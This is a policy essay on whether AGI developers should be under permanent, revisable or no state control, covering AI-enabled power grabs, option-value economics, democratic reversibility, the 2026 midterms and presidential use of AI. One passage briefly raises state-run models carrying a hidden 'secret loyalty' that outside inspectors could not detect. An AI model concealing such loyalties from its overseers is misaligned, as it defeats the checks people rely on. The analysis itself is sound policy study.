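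Amodei then said that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", which he admitted was awkward for someone in his job to say (quoted by Magee on The Health Care Blog). A few weeks later he told an Indian podcast that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power had gathered in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). He attributed this partly to chance in who ended up leading those companies.

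Amodei's warning about companies is more credible than his warning about states, because he gains nothing obvious from it, while any executive facing nationalization might be expected to warn about states. This doesn't show which danger is larger. He seems to consider companies less dangerous than governments, but he has also asked Congress to give the government power to block training and releases, so he presumably doesn't want companies to go unregulated.

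Forethought's later note *AGI and World Government* (2026) compares the two dangers more directly, in a scenario where AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI ends up, in effect, governing the world. It argues that a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. Nobody at home could restrain a government's own project, though other countries might by threatening war or withholding chipmaking supplies.

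The note still prefers a government-led project, although this seems to be an argument for keeping AGI private. If a company won the race to AGI, its AI would by default answer to its chief executive or its board, and the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. At best, a few large shareholders would hold unelected political power. Democracy has a long record of controlling power of that kind, whereas corporate governance has never had to. And if the government would step in anyway, it is better to plan the takeover than to improvise one.

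Forethought attaches the condition that several democracies run the project together, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can resist it. The arrangement should also be explicitly temporary, with an agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members had. The note describes these views as weakly held and covers only what the world-government scenario would make more desirable, leaving aside other considerations.

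So the same research group thinks that centralization is probably bad and that a government-led project would be better than a private one. These positions are consistent because they rest on different assumptions. Hadshar and Davidson assume that several developers could remain roughly level and check one another, and that merging them would remove this check. The later note assumes that one project will pull far ahead regardless, so that rivals cannot check it and the only remaining question is who controls it. The dispute over state control depends heavily on which of these happens. The close race among developers in 2026 supports the first assumption, but it is weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research.

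Neither position supports permanent control by a single government. Even in the scenario most favourable to state control, Forethought wants several governments to share control and a set date for renegotiating the arrangement.

### An invented calculation

The duration of state control matters because small yearly risks add up. One such risk is that a person or small group captures a state AGI project, meaning that they gain control of it and of the government so firmly that no lawful process could remove them. Nobody knows the chance of this in a given year, so the figures below are invented and show only how the risk accumulates.

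If the chance of capture is 1 per cent a year and each year is independent, the project's chance of avoiding capture for five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. The chance of capture over that period is therefore about 5 per cent. The table gives the result for longer periods and for two other invented rates.

| Chance of capture each year | Over 5 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
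| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 3% | 14% | 60% | 95% |

In the middle row, a risk that many people would accept in an emergency grows to a 63 per cent chance of capture within a century. That figure includes captures that might later end, so it measures permanent loss only if something like Finnveden and colleagues' lock-in argument is right. If captured states recovered after 50 years or so, as many dictatorships have, the figure would be much less frightening.

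The yearly risk of capture may depend on how robust American institutions are, which nobody knows. If they are equally likely to be very robust, with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, or fragile, with a risk of 1.9 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent. But the chance of capture over a century falls to about 47 per cent, because robust institutions would probably survive the century and fragile ones would probably be captured early. Treating the years as independent therefore somewhat overstates the long-run danger.

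A more serious objection is that handing AGI back to private companies still leaves a risk each year, since a chief executive could attempt the same thing. Suppose the state keeps control for five years at a yearly risk of 1 per cent and then returns it to private companies for the remaining 95. If the yearly risk under the companies is also 1 per cent, the total over the century is 63 per cent, the same as under permanent state control. If their risk is half as large, the total is about 41 per cent, and if it is twice as large, 86 per cent. The length of state control matters only to the extent that one holder is more dangerous than the other, and no one has measured either risk. Forethought argues that a government can step in against a company, while nobody can step in against the government. That is a reason to think the private risk is lower, but only while the government is stronger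 than the companies.

Timing could matter even more than duration. The years just after a takeover may be the most dangerous, because the government would be acting under emergency powers, it might have a large lead, and courts and legislators would not yet have worked out how to supervise the project. Suppose the risk of capture is 5 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance of capture is then about 9.4 per cent within five years and about 9.7 per cent over all time. An expiry date after five years would remove only about 0.3 percentage points of risk. If capture happens in the first year, the person in charge can ignore the expiry date.

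The risk could just as easily grow. If AI gradually replaces officials and soldiers, fewer people would be left each year to refuse orders. If the annual chance of capture starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, the total chance is 1.5 per cent over five years but about 37 per cent over 30. An expiry date would then prevent nearly all the danger, provided that the government was still weak enough for someone to enforce it.

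The mechanism described at the start of this section suggests that the danger grows over time, because replacing people takes time. The coup scenarios suggest that it peaks early, because exclusive access is most valuable before others catch up. Both could be true, in which case the danger would be high at first, fall, and rise again as machines take over the work. A time limit on state control would help only with the later danger.

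### What permanence adds

Much of the case against permanent control is a case against centralization, however long it lasts. A merger would immediately eliminate rivals, narrow public access and bring the project close to one president. A project set to close in five years would still have these problems until then. Someone persuaded by Hadshar and Davidson should object to the merger itself, and an end date should reassure them only partly.

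If state control of AGI developers were permanent, leaders nobody has yet chosen would inherit it. A century contains 25 American presidential elections, and the winners could include people to whom Congress would never have given such power. Supporters of a takeover, who often picture a government they trust, would have to trust every later government as well.

Irreversible control would also keep the project a monopoly when AI was far more capable than at the takeover. A government that controlled the models of 2026 would still need its civil servants, but by 2060 the models might be able to replace them. Expertise outside the project would fade over the same period. If nobody else had trained a large model for 30 years, a congressional inspector might have to rely on the project's own staff to find out whether the models had a secret loyalty.

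Permanent state control is much less dangerous if it doesn't centralize AI development. A state could keep a permanent power to license or block dangerous models while several companies continued to develop AI. The companies could still expose misconduct, and there would be no state monopoly that plotters could seize in a coup. Officials could abuse the power to refuse a licence, as Carr's threats to broadcasters suggest, but they would have much less power than if they controlled the country's only advanced AI.

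Returning the companies to private owners would not, however, bring back the people who could refuse orders, because the government could still replace its analysts and soldiers with AI that it buys. Private suppliers might notice an illegal use and decline to serve the government, which would be some protection, though the D.C. Circuit's September ruling allows the government to exclude a supplier partly because the supplier might decline. How many people must still agree before a president can use force depends mainly on how the army and the civil service use AI, not on who owns the developers.

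## Reversibility as a safety value

If a country doesn't yet know whether AGI would be safer with a government or a company, it has a reason to avoid steps it cannot reverse. This would be true even if everyone trusted the government completely, because trusted governments also make mistakes and learn from them. Economists developed this argument in the 1970s, mostly thinking about forests.

### Option value

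In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined authorities who must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. Loggers could clear the forest just as easily next year, but nobody could restore it. If the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth but expect to find out, clearing it now would prevent them from acting on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher argued that the authorities should reduce the expected benefits of logging "to reflect the loss of options it entails". Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

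Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in a simple mathematical form. The authorities choose in two periods, and at the start of the second they learn what the forest is worth. If they have to settle the second period's choice now, the best they can do is pick whichever use has the higher average value. If they wait, they see the answer first and then pick. Writing E for the average over everything that might turn out to be true:

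option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

Option value can't be negative, because people who have learned more can still do what they would have done without the new information. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Waiting usually means giving something up, such as the income that cleared land would have earned in the meantime, and it is worthwhile if that loss is smaller than the option value.

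The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives an example of a forest that, if the authorities keep it for now, turns out to be worth either 320 or 60. Clearing it later is worth 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Keeping it for now and deciding later is worth 230, because the authorities would clear the forest if it turned out to be worth only 60.

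People usually cite option value as a reason to preserve things. In this example it also counts against promising to preserve the forest permanently, because that promise loses 40. Permanent state control of AGI looks much like that promise. A government that took control and kept the right to end it would seem certain to do at least as well as one that gave up that right.

*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) describes laboratory experiments in which subjects made portfolio and investment choices. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that people commit themselves less now when they expect more information later.

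Fisher later listed three conditions for option value: uncertainty about costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one irreversible choice. AGI clearly meets the first condition, but the second is more doubtful. A country that waited would probably learn whether rival developers stayed level and whether dangerous skills could be removed from a model. It would learn much less about how its own officials would run an AGI project, since the best evidence would come from letting them run one.

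Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, studies a case of this kind, in which the decision-maker gets new information only by making an irreversible commitment. Waiting then lacks the option value that Arrow and Fisher described, because it produces no new information. A takeover that a later government could end would avoid this problem by serving as an experiment. Delay also sometimes means missing a window of opportunity, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. A government that spent five years studying whether to take over a developer might find that the developer had become too strong to take over.

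### Irreversible losses on both sides

Both sides of the dispute over state control can make the option-value argument. Opponents of permanent control can say that it would be hard to undo, because a private industry would be slow to rebuild once its staff and investors had gone. Supporters can say the same of returning control to private developers, because nobody can recall model weights that have leaked.

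In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws on environmental law to argue that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size or likelihood should pay now for the "option" to prevent it later. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle.

Precautions can be irreversible too, as Sunstein (2008) acknowledges in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. The judge Richard Posner supported early cuts in greenhouse gases because they would preserve the option of stopping climate change more cheaply later. Other writers used the same reasoning about options to argue for smaller or later cuts, because money spent on cuts cannot be recovered. Sunstein thinks the losses from warming justify the spending, but he reaches that conclusion by comparing the size and likelihood of the losses, because the principle of preserving options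 is not enough to settle the question.

American forestry cases offer a smaller example. Courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, so they tended to order projects to stop, except when stopping one would itself cause irreparable damage. For instance, blocking a logging road might protect a forest, but if loggers needed the road to remove diseased trees, blocking it could let the infection spread through the national forests.

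*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. A problem with applying this to AGI is that it would favour whoever already had the models. Freezing the status quo would keep the developers private before a state takeover and in state hands after one.

Planning for the worst case doesn't settle the matter either. The worst outcome of permanent control is an abusive government that nobody can remove. Revisable control, meaning state control that a later decision can end, could have the same worst outcome if the government ignored that decision.

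Revisable control still looks like the natural compromise, since it keeps the models away from private owners for now and leaves the final choice for later. One reason to doubt that it is always better than permanent control is that governments are reluctant to undo large projects. In a 1989 case about a law that makes agencies study environmental effects before they act, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote that a late study would do little good, partly because of a deep-rooted instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". A government that had merged four companies' laboratories and spent a trillion dollars on them would probably be just as reluctant to undo the merger, even if it had promised to review the decision.

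The other reason is that flexibility isn't always good. Sunstein calls the benefit of giving it up "precommitment value", and his example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Supporters of permanent control can argue that future politicians will often be tempted to sell, because the companies' former owners would lobby to get their property back and finance ministries would want the proceeds. If the government could never sell, it would have no reason to listen to either group.

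### A worked example

Option value favors keeping state control revisable, while precommitment value favors making it irreversible. An example with invented numbers shows what the balance between them depends on. Suppose a state has taken control of its AGI developers. With probability 0.8 its custody proves sound, meaning that it guards the models well and obeys the law, and with probability 0.2 it proves abusive. If control is revisable, a later decision wrongly ends sound custody with probability *e* (for error) and ends abusive custody with probability *s* (for success).

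| | Permanent control | Revisable control |
|---|---|---|
| Custody is sound (0.8) | 10 | 10 if kept, −20 if wrongly handed back |
| Custody is abusive (0.2) | −30 | 0 if ended, −30 if not |

Permanent control is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The value of revisable control is:

0.8 × [10(1 − *e*) − 20*e*] − 0.2 × 30(1 − *s*) = 2 − 24*e* + 6*s*

The term 6*s* is the option value, the gain from being able to end abuse. The term 24*e* is the precommitment value, the loss that a binding promise would have prevented. Revisable control is better only if 6*s* is larger than 24*e*, meaning *s* is more than four times *e*.

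If *e* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.5, revisable control is worth 2.6, slightly more than permanent control. If *s* drops to 0.1, it is worth only 0.2. When *e* is 0.25 or higher, revisable control can't be worth more than permanent control, even if it always ends abuse.

This seems to contradict the forest example, where keeping the choice open could never do worse. The examples differ because the forest's managers see the truth before they decide, and then act on it. If *e* is 0 and *s* is 1, the two examples agree, and revisable control is worth 8. Real reviewers might misjudge a government, or judge it correctly but not be obeyed.

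Different people would also probably make the later decision. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* models a two-period choice with an irreversible option and finds that precaution applies more often when the same decision-maker decides in both periods. A president who takes over the AI companies on condition that Congress reviews the takeover in eight years leaves the later choice to a Congress with other interests, and may value that choice less as a result.

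The factor of four arises because sound custody is four times as likely as abusive custody in this example, while each kind of mistake carries the same loss of 30. If the chance of abuse were 0.5, *s* would only have to exceed *e*. If it were 0.05, *s* would have to be more than 19 times *e*. Someone who trusts the state completely should therefore want no right of reversal, though they might first want to check whether that trust is justified.

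That estimate of trust may matter more than option value. If the chance of abuse falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the value of permanent control rises from 2 to 6, a bigger change than the 3 points that a success rate of 0.5 adds. Similarly, in a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD guide, option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. But the guide also describes a survey about water quality in an Iowa lake, with only 158 respondents, where losing the chance to wait a year and learn more came to over 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvement. There have been few other attempts to measure option value, according to the guide.

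### A right that works on the wrong governments

The most questionable assumption in the example is that *s* is a fixed number. An abusive government with a decisive capability is the least likely to give it up, because AI can do the work of the people who would otherwise refuse its orders. A sound government will hand the models back when a court or legislature tells it to, even if the order is mistaken. A right of reversal may therefore work almost perfectly against governments that obey the law and hardly at all against those that don't. In the example, *e* would then stay the same while *s* fell toward zero.

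Abuse comes in degrees, though. In fairly mild cases, officials might hand contracts to friends, hide accidents or run the laboratory badly, without interfering with elections or courts. Voters could end that kind of custody much as Congress ended airline regulation. Severe abuse means using the models to stay in power.

Suppose the 0.2 chance of abuse consists of a 0.15 chance of mild abuse, worth −10, and a 0.05 chance of severe abuse, worth −90. The average is still −30, so permanent control is still worth 2. Now suppose a right of reversal ends mild abuse 60 per cent of the time but never ends severe abuse. It then ends 45 per cent of all abusive custody, and with *e* at 0.1 the earlier formula gives revisable control a value of 2.3, slightly better than permanent control. But because reversal ends only mild abuse, the true value is 0.5, much worse than permanent control.

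A record of successful reversals could mislead for the same reason. A country that had ended state control several times without trouble would have learned only that its past governments were willing to yield control.

This does not make permanent control safer against a severe abuser, since permanent control would not remove one either. In the example, a right of reversal that never works is worse than permanent control only because of the mistakes it allows, so the two would be worth the same if *e* were also zero. The case for keeping a right that fails against tyrants depends on how often it would be used by mistake against decent governments and how much mild abuse it would stop.

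### Using the right early

Defenders of reversibility can reasonably reply that the government should use the right before the capability becomes decisive. A government whose models can write software but can't replace its police still depends on them. Courts and voters could end its control of developers in the ordinary way, so *s* would be high.

The drawback is that reviewers would know less. After a year of state control they would have seen few accidents and few temptations, and some early failures would look like abuse when they were only the confusion of a new agency. The chance of wrongly ending sound custody might therefore start high and fall as evidence came in, while the chance of ending abusive custody would fall as the models improved. With more invented numbers:

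| Review | Chance of a wrong hand-back (*e*) | Chance of ending abuse (*s*) | Value of revisable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

On these numbers, the best time for a review is somewhere in the middle, and a late review is worse than none, even though late reviewers are the best informed. The table leaves out the harm that an abusive government does before the review, and counting it would favour an earlier date.

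It also treats a wrong hand-back as equally bad whenever it happens, which probably undervalues early reviews. Before a capability is decisive, a government that returned a company by mistake could most likely take it over again. If the mistake then left custody worth 5 instead of −20, the early review would be worth 6.6, well above the other two. A country can therefore still undo a hand-back during the same period in which it can still end state control, and most of the value of reversibility comes from that period.

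Holding frequent reviews instead of choosing a date creates more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each review independently has a 5 per cent chance of ending sound custody and a 40 per cent chance of ending abusive custody. With the original payoffs, one review is worth 3.2 and two are worth 3.5. Five are worth only 2.1, about the same as permanent control, because the chance of wrongly ending sound custody at least once has grown to 23 per cent. Results would be better if reviewers learned from earlier reviews, and worse if the same lobbyists could try again at each one.

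Nobody knows when a capability will become decisive, and the people running a state project would probably find out before anyone outside it. A review fixed for the fifth year could easily come too late. Tying the first review to what the models can do, with some margin for error, would be safer, but whether the review takes place might then depend on the government's own test results.

The reply also assumes an early period, which some arguments for a takeover rule out. If the government acts because a company already has a model that could overpower a state, the government holds a decisive capability from the first day, and *s* may be low from the start. If it acts well before that point, it has time to reverse the decision but a weaker reason to take control, because the danger is still a forecast. The takeovers that are easiest to justify as emergencies are therefore the hardest to reverse.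 For those, the last good opportunity to set terms comes before the government has the weights, while it still needs the company's engineers, a court order or a vote in Congress to get them.

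## Reversibility as a democratic value

Option value gives any government, democratic or not, a reason to keep choices open when it decides under uncertainty. Democracies have a further reason. Under majority rule, people who lose a vote must obey a law they opposed, and this is fair partly because they may win the next vote and repeal it. If a majority puts AGI under state control in a way that no later majority can end, its opponents and everyone who was too young to vote lose the chance to reverse the decision.

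### Why losers accept a majority's decision

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper asked how a country could organize its institutions so that bad rulers did limited damage. He thought political theorists had spent too long asking who should rule. He called a government democratic if people could remove it without bloodshed, for instance through an election, and tyrannical if they could get rid of it only by revolution. Because his test applies to rulers rather than policies, a country could keep AGI in public hands for centuries and still pass, as long as voters could replace the people in charge.

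In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski described democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, and wrote that its essential feature is that "nothing is decided definitively". Losing parties go into opposition instead of fighting because they expect a fair chance of winning later.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large that chance has to be. Suppose a party values a term in power at 10, a term in opposition at 2, and rejecting the election result, with the violence and risk that involves, at 4. If it wins future elections with probability *p*, obeying the rules is worth about 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) per term, which is more than 4 only if *p* is above 0.25. With state control of AGI, an incumbent might use AI to push the opposition's chances below that threshold. Power would also be worth more, which would make seizing it more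 tempting.

Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, distinguishes a later majority's power to revise a law from its power to reverse the law's consequences. He treats the power to revise as a condition of legitimate majority rule, because majority rule works over time only if a former minority can become the majority and change the law. But revising a law may do little to reverse its consequences. A country whose parliament gives up nuclear power still has to store radioactive waste for some ten thousand years. Andrae argues that if the burden of undoing a decision is more than a society can bear, later generations have only a formal right to undo it.

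He also notes that politicians sometimes advertise a policy as irreversible. In 2012 the president of the European Central Bank called the euro irreversible to reassure people who feared that it would collapse. A government might say the same about state control of AGI to reassure investors and allies, who like to know what will last.

### Nuclear power and the limits of majority rule

In the 1970s and early 1980s, huge crowds of West Germans protested against nuclear power stations and new American missiles, while elected governments approved them. Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"; Guggenberger and Offe, 1984) collects essays on whether a majority had the right to make such decisions.

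In his work on majority rule, the sociologist Claus Offe used the example of nuclear waste, which would shape the lives of people thousands of years later as if it were a fact of nature. He thought military and armaments decisions were similar. *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (Chaloupek 2004), a review of Offe's collected essays, summarizes his broader argument that majorities can decide legitimately only within legal and practical guarantees that they can't vote away. Without these guarantees, politicians who have won once can use their majority to make their power permanent.

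Offe proposed supplementing majority rule rather than abandoning it, for example with federal procedures, more decentralization, and more say for voters over when to vote and on which questions. Chaloupek found the proposals about timing and subject matter rather vague and unconvincing. Voting on whether to vote does seem to raise the same problem again, since someone has to win that vote too.

In *Technische Eingriffe in die Natur als Problem der politischen Ethik*, a chapter in the Guggenberger and Offe volume, Spaemann (1984) took up the related question of which side effects people can reasonably be expected to bear. He applied it to nuclear fission and genetic manipulation, and to the state's responsibility for their consequences. With AGI, many of the people who bear the side effects will live in countries that had no vote on it.

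Another response is to suspend majority rule when the stakes are too high. Bangert argues in *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* that the legitimacy of majority decisions is increasingly questionable in conflicts over sustainability. In the 1970s, the philosopher Hans Jonas wondered whether a well-meaning tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices better than a democracy. Suspending majority rule is a worse remedy for AGI than it was for the environment, because a tyrant with AGI could be as hard to remove as any of the harms he was supposed to prevent.

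For the West German protesters, the cautious choice was also the reversible one, because a country that decides not to build a nuclear power station can build one later. Neither side in the dispute over AGI has that advantage. If AGI is left to private companies, a company's board might decide to publish a model's weights, or the company might grow too powerful to regulate. Either change could be irreversible, and neither would require a public vote.

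International control raises another difficulty. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, points out that majority rule works only if an outvoted minority accepts the result instead of leaving. In the European Union an outvoted minority is often a majority in its own country. The same would be true of an AGI project shared by several democracies, the arrangement that Forethought prefers. A member country's voters could replace their entire government and still be unable to change what the project did. The country could leave, but the other members might not let it take a copy of the weights.

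### The case for binding later majorities

On 6 September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

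Jefferson argued that laws should expire even though a new generation could repeal any it disliked, because factions, bribery and private interests get in the way of repeal. His argument applies well to a state AGI project, whose contractors and employees could keep it going by blocking a repeal bill. If the law authorizing the project had an expiry date, they would have to get a new law passed. Periodic reauthorization is a milder form of the same idea.

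Madison replied in February 1790 that a government that lapsed regularly would lose the respect people give to old institutions, and that each lapse would risk an interval with no government. Property that depended on expiring laws would lose value and cause violent disputes. He also argued that later generations benefit from what earlier ones did, so it is fair to leave them some of the debts, such as the cost of winning independence. In his view, people who could repeal a law and don't can be taken to accept it.

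For AGI, Madison's worry about a gap between one set of laws and the next is the more serious one. If the legal basis of a state project lapsed on a fixed day, whoever held the weights would have no lawful instructions about what to do with them. But Madison's argument that silence implies consent works only if people are able to speak up, and Jefferson was probably right that repeal is harder than it looks.

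The West Germans who wrote the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, had reason to distrust majorities, because in 1933 the German parliament had given Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws. Article 79 lets two-thirds of each chamber amend the Basic Law, but forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, the principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into federal states. Andrae points out that the article doesn't list this ban among the things it protects, so two-thirds of parliament could in theory delete it and then change everything else. Most German legal scholars think the ban is protected too.

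Some early American states tried something similar. North Carolina's constitution of 1776 said that its declaration of rights "ought never to be violated on any pretence whatsoever", and those of Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Arkansas declared some provisions "forever inviolate".

In a 2002 article, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that the rule against unrepealable statutes has no good justification and that legislatures should sometimes be allowed to bind their successors openly. They noted that legislatures already do this by borrowing money and signing long contracts. In their view, a promise that later majorities can't break would let a government make commitments that others believe, and passing a bad entrenched law is no different in kind from passing any other bad law.

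The usual worry is that a party about to lose an election would entrench its policies. Posner and Vermeule can answer that parties do this anyway. Andrae cites a 1989 paper by the economists Persson and Svensson, who modelled how a government can limit the choices of a successor with different goals. Their examples include Margaret Thatcher's reforms and the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments.

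This defence works best for laws that leave the rest of the political system intact. Voters can still assemble the supermajority needed to remove an entrenched tax rule that turns out badly, but the people running a bad AGI project may be able to stop the supermajority needed to end it from forming.

### Whether a ban on private AGI is like a right

A permanent ban on private AGI would bind later majorities, as constitutional rights do. Few people object that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, prevents today's voters from bringing it back. The amendment permanently forbids private property in human beings because owning people destroys the freedom and equality that democracy depends on.

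Other permanent rules look more like taking a choice away from somebody else. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers' working hours. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that a constitution "is not intended to embody a particular economic theory". A constitutional amendment that required the state to own the steel industry, or forbade it to, would embody such a theory.

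The comparison depends on what private AGI could do. If its owner could overpower the state or dictate the result of an election, a ban would protect later voters' ability to decide anything at all, much as Article 79 does. If private AGI were only very profitable, or gave bad advice, later voters could regulate it themselves, and a permanent ban would take an ordinary economic decision away from them.

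Like Weber's claim about force, this argument justifies keeping only decisive capabilities out of private hands. It also supports limits on the state, because a ban on private ownership that left the government with an AGI it could use against voters would fail the test used to justify the ban.

### Permanent custody under changing governments

If the state keeps AGI forever while elections keep changing who runs it, the country is a democracy by Popper's test. By Przeworski's test it falls short on one point, because voters have permanently settled who owns AGI, though they can still change the project's director, budget, purposes and rules on releasing models.

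Democracies already keep their armies permanently in public hands, and few people object that this takes a choice away from voters. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, discusses an article by the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett that proposes treating parts of the AI industry like nuclear weapons or central banks. He thinks their argument has some force for the most capable models but almost none for the thousands of companies that build products on top of them.

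An opposition party doesn't need an army, but it would need AI to analyse the budget, draft bills and run its campaign. If the state had the only advanced models, the party would depend on the government it was trying to defeat for access, and officials could see what it asked. Permanent custody is easier to defend if companies can sell access to good models, or if somebody outside the government's control runs the service.

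### What changed hands in November 2026

Changes of government are also less complete than they sound. In the elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans. The Associated Press (AP) called the Senate that night (AP report carried by PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026) and later called the House, once the Democrats had passed the 218 seats they needed (The Indian Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026). Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026) gives them at least 54 Senate seats, seven of them taken from Republicans, and about 255 House seats by an AP estimate. Two Senate races were still undecided the next day.

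When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the Democrats will get the committee chairs, control of hearings and the power to issue subpoenas. Republican leaders had used these mostly to promote AI development, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) notes that they declined to pass restrictions. Some Democrats want restrictions. In a post quoted by MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the party to make a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence its first priority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised, including one into Nvidia and the Commerce Department promised by Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House.

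The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that, despite the election, Trump keeps his veto and the government's enforcement powers until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats have 54 and 255, so they would need 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. If the government had nationalized the AI companies in 2025, the election would have changed who could question the companies' managers, but Trump would still have chosen those managers.

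Whoever becomes president in 2029 will inherit what the Trump administration has built, including the power to exclude a developer as a security risk, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in September. A Republican who likes that power today has to imagine a Democratic president using it. Likewise, if Congress had already enacted Senator Sanders's tax, Trump's appointees would probably be casting the government's votes on the boards of AI companies.

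The prospect of a change in power also affects how people behave beforehand. Engadget observed after the election that AI companies still need Trump for government contracts, but that being close to him could look bad once Democrats begin investigating. Officials in a state AGI project would have a similar reason to be careful, as long as they believed the other party might soon have access to their emails.

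Control of Congress often changes at midterm elections, and the losing party has given up its committee chairs. This is only modest evidence that losers will give up power, because the party had no means of keeping the chairs. It doesn't show what a president with a decisive capability would do after losing.

### Congress, the courts and a president with AI

Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the main limit on American presidents has been practical. One person can't supervise nearly three million federal employees, who can delay orders, misread them or quietly resist. Under a theory the Supreme Court's majority now supports, the Constitution gives the president complete control of the executive branch, but no president has been able to exercise it. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make that control possible.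 A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his preferences and supply his "opinion" on questions he had never considered.

He describes four other ways in which AI could strengthen a president:

- Constant AI-enabled attacks could justify emergency powers that never lapse.
- Automated enforcement could apply every law to everyone, without the discretion that has softened harsh statutes.
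- The government could flood the public with personalized messages, since the First Amendment doesn't limit its own speech.
- Secret military systems could act before Congress or the courts knew anything about it.

Rozenshtein says none of this requires AGI. His best evidence is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. Anyone can download that model, so Meta could not have refused. But sorting emails is a much smaller task than running the government, and he invented several of his most alarming scenes, such as a propaganda system that buries a scandal in 2027.

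O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to reach the federal workforce "in this administration or a future one". This matters for permanent state custody because changes of government are supposed to be its safeguard. Career officials now stay on from one president to the next and slow each of them down. If each new president could install AI that follows his preferences on the first day, he would take over far more completely than presidents do today. Elections would still change the officeholders, but the losers in Przeworski's account would have more to fear and less reason to accept the result.

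Congress and the courts would have to do more of the restraining, and Rozenshtein doubts that they can. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when he spoke, which suggests that presidents of both parties rarely give up such powers. Judges tend to defer when a president invokes national security, though there are several exceptions, including the Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling. He suggests that Congress make emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, require its own approval before the government deploys very capable AI, and create an inspector general with technical staff and access to secrets. A president could veto all of these measures, and he concedes that "both parties want presidential power when they control it".

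Bhagwat and Brownstein (2025), in *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, propose expert agencies that would advise Congress and draft bipartisan bills for fast-track votes. This would make it easier for Congress to reconsider state control of AGI, because supporters of the status quo couldn't keep a bill off the agenda. The president could presumably still veto a bill that passed. Courts need evidence as well as independence. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, warns that a model built around the Oval Office could reshape the government's records along with its decisions. If the only account of why the government acted is a model's output, a judge may have little to review.

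### A hand-back that voters cannot undo

Returning AGI to private owners can be a harder test of the democratic argument than permanent state custody, because the return may itself be irreversible. Suppose the state has run AGI for several years and Congress votes to hand it back. The owners would say that state control had proved fully reversible. But four years later, a new majority that wants to restrict what the company does is unable to do so.

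The company could resist the government even without a decisive capability. Hospitals, banks and the army might depend so heavily on its models that it would only have to threaten to withdraw them. The contract of sale might promise compensation for new restrictions. Congress could buy the company back, but the Constitution requires just compensation for property that the government takes, and the price might be more than any Congress would pay. The company could also spend its profits on defeating its critics. Baig and Annett worry about economic power turning into political power in this way, and favour public ownership partly to prevent it. Khanna would prefer the state to act as a referee, which works only while the state can still penalize companies.

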